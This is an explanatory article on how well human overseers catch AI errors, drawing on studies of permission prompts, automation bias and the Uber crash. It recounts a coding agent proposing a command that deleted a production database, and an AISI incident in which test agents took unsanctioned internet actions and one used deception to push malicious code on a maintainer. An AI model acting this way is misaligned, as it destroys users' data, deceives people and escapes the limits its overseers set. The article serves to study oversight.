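# Does a human in the loop make AI systems safe? The tools people need to find and correct AI errors

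## What is a human in the loop supposed to do?

A human in the loop is a person who reviews, approves or changes what an AI system does before it takes effect. Examples include a doctor who confirms or rejects a computer's reading of a scan and a programmer who approves a coding assistant's commands. Companies and lawmakers put people in this role as a safeguard because they expect the system to make mistakes and want someone able to catch them. But the presence of an overseer "does not entail reliable oversight", as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

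### One evening, two errors

On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He had handed most of the work to Claude Code, an agent from the company Anthropic. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The tool that matters here is Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created, the state file, and acts on whatever that file lists. Grigorev told the story in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

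Grigorev caught the first error when Terraform's plan listed about a hundred resources to create instead of the five or six he expected. He stopped the agent, asked why, and worked out that the state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one treated the existing infrastructure as absent. By then the agent had created some duplicates, and he told it to delete only those.

He missed the second. During the cleanup he copied an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it. This put the state file of his live course platform into the working folder, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time. That "looked logical" to him, and he let it run. The command deleted the platform's entire infrastructure, including the automatic backups and a database with two and a half years of student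 work. AWS had a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account, and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev was the overseer, the person whose task is to notice and correct an AI system's errors. He was also the agent's user. Agents are usually overseen by their users, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that this leaves almost all the checking to people who have few means of doing it well. A diagnostic tool is anything that helps an overseer see that something is wrong, where, and why. Terraform's list of planned changes was one. A correction tool is anything that lets an overseer stop, change, undo or prevent a fault once it is found. The ability to halt the agent and the hidden backup were both correction tools.

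Grigorev teaches Terraform, so a lack of skill does not explain why he caught one error and missed the other. He caught the first because the list showed it to him. Before the cleanup, he had told the agent to list what it would delete, but the destroy command ran with automatic approval, and he did not read a list that would have named the production database.

### Where the person stands

Many agents pause for a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before it runs. Grigorev had switched these prompts off, so he was in effect watching the agent's steps instead of approving them, and the agent was already creating duplicates while he was still taking in the plan.

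A person can oversee an AI agent in four ways. The first is to limit what the agent can reach before it starts work. Claude Code had advised Grigorev to give the new website its own Terraform project, separate from the course platform, but he declined to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. The second is to approve each step, which is what "in the loop" means in the strict sense. The third is to watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, which specialists call being "on the loop". The fourth is to review the work afterwards, when the person can only repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Grigorev was in this position when he refreshed the course website and it would not load.

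Products mix these positions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme that OpenAI set out for Operator, its web-browsing agent. Operator declined some high-risk tasks outright, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, and required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, so one user could encounter all three during a single errand.

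The Singapore document, which drew on more than a hundred contributors, assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends requiring approval for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. The Singapore government's own framework lists four triggers for asking a person: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and any boundary the user has set. This approach seems sensible, and it would have flagged `terraform destroy`. But a prompt at that moment would only have made Grigorev pause, because he had already seen the command and thought it reasonable. He needed to be told that the state file had changed.

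Some of the confusion about the role comes from its history. Mitchell and colleagues trace the human in the loop to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation, the operator of an automated system was there to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person was there to authorise a consequential act. In machine learning, people supplied labels and feedback to improve a model. The user who answers an agent's permission prompt now does all three jobs with one click, but each job has a different standard for doing it well. Someone labelling training data can occasionally be wrong without much harm, because training uses a great many labels. An authoriser who approves everything has still formally authorised it. But a person who is there to prevent harm can fail completely by carelessly approving a single action.

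### Notice, diagnose, decide, correct

Safety policies put a human in the loop to prevent harm, which takes four steps. The overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, diagnose the problem, decide what to do, and correct it in time. A failure at any step is enough to defeat the protection.

With the hundred resources, Grigorev completed all four steps, a little late. With the destroy command, he never began the first step because nothing seemed wrong to him. Once the website was down, he easily noticed the problem and diagnosed it by looking at the AWS console. Correcting it took a full day and depended on a backup he had not known about.

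Timing alone can determine whether a human in the loop is able to prevent harm. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, with an Uber employee at the wheel whose job was to take over if the system failed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the timing from the official crash investigation. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down for the last six seconds, got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The driver was inattentive, but the car's computer had been producing signs of trouble for more than five seconds before it warned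 the one person who could have braked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over a hundred experts, also lists speed as one of the main limits on human review. It calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications and says there is a case for it wherever a wrong decision can do serious harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing, but it also calls it "often impractical". A chat service with millions of users produces answers faster than anyone could read them. Human bias and error can compound the machine's mistakes, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own judgement. The report gives limitations for every safeguard it lists, from filtered training data to watermarks, and suggests using several in layers. It therefore doesn't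 single out human review as flawed, but it doesn't support relying on a reviewer alone.

### What the overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a careful account of when oversight works, drawing on computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person assigned to oversee a system can lack any of these, so their presence alone does not make oversight effective.

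Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough. An overseer has no causal power if the stop button doesn't work or if their objections go unread by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and distinguish them from options that are real but costly, such as halting a whole production line. People seem to notice whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of intelligent support for overseers, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings are about perceptions and don't show how many crashes a real choice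 would prevent.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what state it is in, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The knowledge need not be perfect. Grigorev could have stopped the destroy command, and he wanted to keep his database, but he lacked epistemic access because he didn't know one fact about one file.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. In the Uber car, the system had been driving for 19 minutes without requiring the employee to do anything. Self-control therefore depends partly on how an employer designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which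 draws on workshops and the psychology of work, also links self-control to job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. The paper's counterexample is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Less extreme cases are probably more common. A hiring manager who must both guard against unfair rejections and invite only the strongest candidates has a job with conflicting goals. An overseer who has to file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may stop overriding.

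The conditions roughly match the four steps. Noticing and diagnosing errors require epistemic access, deciding well requires fitting intentions, correcting requires causal power, and doing any of these reliably requires self-control. On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An overseer without real power or knowledge is therefore a poor safeguard, and also a poor candidate for blame. After the Uber crash, however, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, which Chiodo and colleagues regard as scapegoating because the warning came late and the company had a weak safety culture.

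*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a similar list. Reviewers need usable evidence and enough time to weigh it, and they must be both allowed and able to change the outcome. Without these, it argues, approval becomes "largely formal". Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that reduces knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. Listing time separately is useful to whoever sets up the arrangement, because they can decide in advance how many seconds or minutes reviewers get for each decision.

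Neither list gives a number for how effective an overseer is. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they do not address how much a given setting requires. An organisation can check the conditions before deploying a system and find out that its overseer is bound to fail. If all four seem to hold, it still has to measure the catch rate, the share of real errors that the overseer stops.

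### How much the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues ask how much the person's answers can change the result. They treat the human as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that queries an outside source, the oracle, at certain points and continues with the answer. They measure the human's influence by the number of "real queries", questions where different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the system does not count as a real query.

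Their example is a route planner in a car. In what they call trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The driver enters a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In an endpoint action, there is one query, at the end. The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, there are several queries, with no limit set in advance. The driver types that they want to visit a sibling, and the planner asks when they are going, who is going with them and what they are carrying. Each question depends on the answers so far. The planner may end up suggesting the train, or a date nearer the sibling's birthday.

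By this standard, a permission prompt that offers only yes or no is trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues put the Uber car in the same class, which is a little strained, since a driver who takes the wheel does more than stop the car. Some agent software gives the person more options. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets the person edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. They also cite Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand control back so that the person can change the details before anything runs. A long session in which the user keeps correcting the agent may amount to an involved interaction even if no single prompt does.

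The classification is good at exposing sham arrangements. If a system prompts its overseer with twenty questions but discards the answers, none of those questions count as interaction. Chiodo and colleagues also favour involved interaction for safety, because each question whose answer is used lets the person see some of what the machine is doing and gives them a chance to step in before it finishes. Their argument is theoretical, and they list several drawbacks. Long exchanges tire people, frequent contact can be mistaken for close attention, and after many rounds it becomes hard to say whose decision caused a bad result.

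They are also clear that a person, unlike an abstract oracle, can find one form of a question much harder to answer than another. In theory, twenty yes-or-no questions about a journey are equivalent to one choice from a list of every possible combination of answers. A driver can answer the twenty questions, but could not practically choose from the list, which would have 1,048,576 entries.

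## How much protection does a human check add?

An overseer who is good at every part of the job can still let a third of errors through. The catch rate is the product of the success rates of the four steps:

catch rate = P(notice) × P(diagnose, having noticed) × P(decide well, having diagnosed) × P(correct in time, having decided well)

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the overseer stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the errors, or about 66%. At 95% per step, the overseer stops about 81%. To stop nine errors in ten, the overseer would have to succeed at each step more than 97% of the time.

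Each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying the rates works even if the steps affect one another. The calculation assumes that the overseer needs all four steps, but sometimes three are enough. For example, a person who sees a strange command in a permission prompt can refuse it without working out what is wrong with it. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, together they stop about 73% of errors.

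Because the success rates of the steps multiply, one weak step keeps the overall catch rate low. If an overseer notices only 20% of errors but completes each of the three later steps 90% of the time, the catch rate is about 15%. Perfecting the later steps would raise it to 20%, while doubling the rate of noticing would raise it to 29%. A better undo button does little for someone who sees nothing wrong, as Grigorev saw nothing wrong with the destroy command. Running the wrong checks doesn't help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, an error that gives no visible warning and passes the checks provided.

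### Adding a second check

When an organisation adds a separate check, an error escapes only if both checks miss it, so the miss rates multiply. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory where a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. The researcher misses 20% of the hazards and the AI misses 30% of those, so 6% escape both. If a tired researcher on the night shift spots only half the hazards, the same AI reduces the share that escapes from 50% to 15%.

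Radpour was responding to a claim, based on a laboratory safety benchmark, that current models are unsafe for laboratory use, partly because they failed to identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objected that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. A mediocre AI can be worth having as a second check, and the same reasoning applies to a mediocre human checking a good AI.

The calculation holds only if the researcher acts on the AI's warnings, as Radpour acknowledges, and if the misses are independent, which means that the AI must do just as well on the hazards the researcher missed as on the others. Radpour argues that the misses should be close to independent because people miss hazards through fatigue, tunnel vision and habit, and a language model has none of these. The paper doesn't measure whether this is true. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic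 errors from 22% to 12%. The drop shows that a second check can help, but without the AI's own error rate we can't tell whether the misses were independent.

If they are not, the 6% could be anything from zero to 20%, even with the same two catch rates. It is zero if the AI catches everything the researcher misses, and 20% if the AI misses all of those hazards too. In the second case the AI adds nothing, although it still catches 70% of hazards when tested on its own.

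### Do people and AI miss the same errors?

Radpour calls correlated errors "the most dangerous regime" and gives the example of people who defer to a wrong AI. But misses can overlap even when neither side has seen the other's answer, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In an invented example, half the hazards are easy, and the researcher and the AI each catch 95% of them. The other half are hard, and the researcher catches 65% and the AI 45%. The averages are still 80% and 70%, and within each half the misses are independent. Yet almost 10% of all hazards now escape both, instead of 6%.

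Shared difficulty can make joint errors much more common. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models read their teammates in cooperative tasks, including the card game Hanabi. A statistical model that accounted only for how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each language model was predicted that the language models would err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

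In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people and AI make errors on the same items. They collected human judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets, with questions such as whether an assistant's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. They compared the most common answer among three people, working without AI help, with the answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model. The people's answer was right on 62.5% of the items and the model's on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the items, but both were wrong on 22%. The gap was proportionally wider on the household-robot tasks, where both were wrong on 11.7% of the items against an expected 3.3%.

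Some of this overlap may come from the test itself. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which models make many mistakes, and they admit that some of the official answers are debatable. For one robot task, "slice the potato without guidance", the official answer is "refuse". If an official answer is wrong, a person and an AI who both give the sensible answer are counted as making the same error. Doubtful labels probably don't account for most of the gap, but they make its exact size uncertain.

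*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so deference to the AI can't explain any overlap in their errors. To get the expected figures below, we multiplied the clinicians' error rate by the AI's in each study.

| Study | AI | Readings | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
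|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 1,548 | 83 | 73 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 840 | 169 | 103 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | simulated | 5,149 | 367 | 230 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | simulated | 4,480 | 463 | 191 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 4,336 | 234 | 151 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | real | 10,580 | 1,371 | 663 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 288 | 14 | 14 |

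Only the spinal X-ray study fits the independence assumption. The colorectal study disagrees with it, and these two matter most here because they used a real AI, whereas a simulated system's errors depend on how the researchers built the simulation. The colorectal study deserves more weight because it is much larger, with 504 video clips against 12 X-ray images. The X-ray results still suggest that independence is possible on some tasks, so an organisation has to measure how much human and AI errors overlap on its own tasks.

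Shi and colleagues also calculated a correlation of 0.41 between the person's and the model's results, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always succeed and fail on the same items. If the same correlation held in Radpour's laboratory, about 13.5% of hazards would escape both checks, more than twice the 6% in the original calculation. The researcher alone misses 20%, so the AI would still be useful, but it would catch about a third of the hazards the researcher misses instead of 70%. The correlation between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, so in this test a person was a more independent check on one AI than another AI was.

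Overlap also makes agreement between an overseer and an AI less reassuring than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest partly on the same information. This person counts the shared evidence twice and makes worse decisions as a result.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that shows what a person adds to an automated check on an agent's actions. It announced that a classifier, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, would replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent.

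A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

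The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

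Using both the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 143 for the testers alone and 937 for the classifier alone. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

The testers added little protection mainly because they caught few commands overall, but also because their catches overlapped with the classifier's. The classifier let 116 commands through. If the testers had blocked 13.6% of those, as they did of the whole set, they would have caught about 16. They caught 6, and chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than 1% of the time. The protection a second check adds depends on its catch rate among the errors the first check misses, which here was about 5%.

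People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many similar requests. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who had clicked through 50 prompts by then may have been hastier from the start.

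The classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session was, so Radpour was right that an AI check doesn't tire along with the person. Tiredness therefore can't explain why the person and the classifier missed the same commands. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

The total of 943 assumes that either the user or the classifier can block a command alone. But when the classifier blocks a command, the agent sometimes asks the user for approval. If users could overrule every block and answered as these testers did, only the 137 commands (13%) that both the testers and the classifier rejected would be stopped. Users would presumably look more carefully after learning that the classifier had blocked a command, but the experiment did not test this.

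### How far the result carries

The testers were working on an artificial project with no code or data of their own to lose, so people may well be more careful with their own production database. However, in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and the developers on such systems may differ in other ways, but the results don't support the idea that high stakes alone make people read the prompts.

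The experiment also covers only one type of decision, whether to approve a single command that was obviously dangerous. Grigorev's destroy command was dangerous because a file had changed earlier. A user who knows the project might catch an error like that when a classifier would not, or might miss it as Grigorev did. The 13.6% figure doesn't measure how well people review a plan or finished work.

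Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and used it to justify a change that many users would welcome because it interrupts them less. Its article gives no false-alarm rate for either people or the classifier, which is a serious omission because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the difference between 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier is far too large for a slightly favourable design to explain. The most important finding for human oversight, that people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, doesn't depend on the classifier.

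Anthropic also looked at real work, where mistakes could affect the users themselves. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the sessions and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, though that advice makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

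### A reviewer who said no

Human review can work even against an AI system that is trying to get past it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes one case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

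The maintainer had help from other people. Willison (2026), in a blog post that reproduces parts of AISI's technical report, shows that a suspicious outside user tested the code and that someone warned publicly that it contained malware. According to AISI, the person who opened the code did so in an isolated environment built for that purpose. This check differed from a permission prompt in several ways. The tester could run the code safely and see what it did, and the maintainer could read a warning from someone with no part in the agent's work. Delay was safe because nothing would enter the project until a maintainer accepted it. The request also came from a stranger, whereas a permission prompt comes from a tool the user has chosen and has probably already approved many times that day. Any of these differences might explain why this review succeeded where most of Anthropic's testers failed,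 but we can't tell from a single incident which of them mattered.

It also doesn't give a catch rate, because the maintainer stopped one attempt and nobody knows how many other maintainers would have done the same. AISI's own staff were slower to notice. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. After that automated alert, staff were able to diagnose and correct the problem, and within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

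AISI credits human judgement and ordinary good practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but judges that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's out-of-scope actions during an evaluation.

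## Why do people miss errors they were placed to catch?

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines decades before AI agents existed, mostly in aircraft and industrial control rooms. Their findings are mainly about noticing errors, the first of the overseer's four steps. Some overseers miss an error because they have stopped looking. Others look at the error but accept it, because the machine has already given an answer or because they no longer know the work well enough to see what is wrong.

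### Watching a machine that seldom fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work that automation leaves to people in process plants and on flight decks. Engineers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much as they can and give operators the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

People cannot stay vigilant for long when very little happens. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies, put the limit at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings is a classic way to keep them attentive, but they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

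Complacency is a separate problem, because it can affect someone who has just started monitoring. A person who has seen a system work correctly many times expects it to keep working, and checks it less. *Looks Fine to Me* quotes one of 12 regular AI users interviewed before its experiment: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on complacency in its official report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, among other settings, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

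Nobody can check everything, so it is partly sensible to check a reliable system less. But this means that when a system makes fewer errors, the number that get through may not fall by as much. If an agent's error rate halves while its user's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, just as many errors get through as before.

Rarity also causes people who are still looking to miss errors, because most signs of trouble are ambiguous. Suppose that 80% of dangerous commands look odd, and so do 5% of safe ones. If half of all commands were dangerous, an odd-looking one would be dangerous 94% of the time. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, an odd-looking one is dangerous less than 2% of the time, and an overseer would have to investigate about 63 of them to find one dangerous command. The overseer learns from experience, correctly, that odd-looking commands are nearly always safe, and will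 then probably approve the dangerous one too.

### The Uber test car

The operator of the Uber car had completed the same test route 73 times with the automated system in control. Her job was to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to record unusual events on a tablet. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone. On an earlier pass along the stretch of road where the crash happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She last looked up about one second before the impact.

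An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, which it called "a typical effect of automation complacency".

Complacency and negligence are hard to separate in a job where inattention almost never has consequences. Watching television at the wheel could be called plain negligence, and Uber forbade operators to use their phones. Fading vigilance can't be the main explanation, because the show was already playing when the trip began. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from cameras pointed at the operators. In the last quarter of 2017, the company had even rewarded this operator for her performance.

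Uber had also removed the other checks that might have made her lapse harmless. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

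Uber's engineers had programmed its own system to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, to prevent needless stops and give the operator time to take over. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the system would not brake hard just to soften it. The design therefore relied most on the operator in rare, sudden emergencies, when a bored person is least likely to be ready. There was no other check, so any hazard that both the system and the operator missed would end in a crash.

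### When the machine answers first

The Uber operator received almost no advice from the machine. Overseers who do receive advice are also prone to automation bias. They make errors of commission when they act on bad advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. For example, a doctor who assumes a scan is clear because the AI didn't mark it, and so misses a disease, makes an error of omission.

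Both forms appear in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes reading experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy, so knowing that these systems make mistakes is evidently not enough. Sánchez cautions that the studies showing harm are small or weakly designed, and that larger randomised trials found that AI improves detection overall. These findings are compatible because people who follow an AI that is usually right will do better on average but worse on the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases an overseer is there to catch.

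Unlike a complacent person, someone with automation bias may be looking carefully, but the AI's suggestion directs their search. For example, a person reading a scan examines the spot the AI has marked and judges whether the mark is reasonable, instead of checking the whole scan.

People who have already seen an answer tend to adjust it instead of working one out from scratch. This tendency, called anchoring, doesn't depend on trust in machines. Mitchell and colleagues note that it makes people more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. People who use agents normally see the AI's work first. A programmer who asks for a function gets a finished one, and has to judge it without having thought about how they would have written it.

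Approval fatigue may explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session. People develop it by answering many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, whereas vigilance fades during long periods when nothing happens. Users must answer each prompt before they get the result they want, and clicking "yes" lets the work continue. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said that even a long conversation with an agent could be mindless if the user's replies amounted to "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

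### Losing track of the work

An overseer also needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening and understanding what it implies. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and decisions they could use later, more than readings. Someone who has only been monitoring doesn't have these, so if they have to act quickly, they act on very little information. Grigorev was in this position when he approved the destroy command without knowing that the agent had replaced the state file.

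*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how supervising an AI agent affects a person's awareness of dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate users, such as a box that is already ticked or a fee that appears only at the end. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on manipulative websites by themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. When supervising, they watched a recording of the agent at work and could pause it, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

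Supervision mostly helped. The paper's text says that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone avoided it anyway, and a decline in two. These are some of the larger effects, along with the two declines:

| Manipulation | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
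| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Claims about what other people chose | 100% | 91% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so both declines could be due to chance. The gains are more consistent, but not all of them came from the supervisors' oversight. Tang and colleagues had picked Operator because it avoided more manipulation than any other agent in their earlier tests. Many supervisors also ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. In this study, that caution let them avoid a manipulation without knowing it was there.

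People noticed less when they supervised the agent. When asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, they said no 66% of the time after supervising and 59% after working alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, in which the supervisor watches the agent's path and overlooks the rest of the page. One participant said of a product, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another approved the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised that the bags might be too small.

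The screen made errors even easier to miss. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants said they often missed actions while switching between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing left them less time to examine the website.

### Checks that could not find the fault

The overseers discussed so far were mostly passive, but in *Looks Fine to Me* people missed errors while they were actively checking. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most had intermediate Python skills. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The defects were seeded errors, which someone places in the work on purpose to measure how often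 overseers catch them.

Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in each function. The silent defects passed these checks, while the visible failures did not and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not guarantee correct code.

One function was supposed to calculate what each member of a business owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. A participant who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code might not have found anything wrong. Testing a cancelled charge was reasonable, but the total would still have been right. To expose the error, a test had to include a refund, such as a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same person, for which the function returned $50 instead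 of zero. The participant then had to realise that $50 was wrong, correct the code and test it again. A careful participant could also have found the mistake by reading the code.

Checking broke down at every one of these stages. This is how it ended in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded result:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
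| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task and ran only checks that could not have found the fault. Laziness isn't a good explanation, since people went beyond the compulsory checks in more than 90% of the tasks. Correcting a defect was easier than finding it. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 30 cases where a targeted test led them to recognise it.

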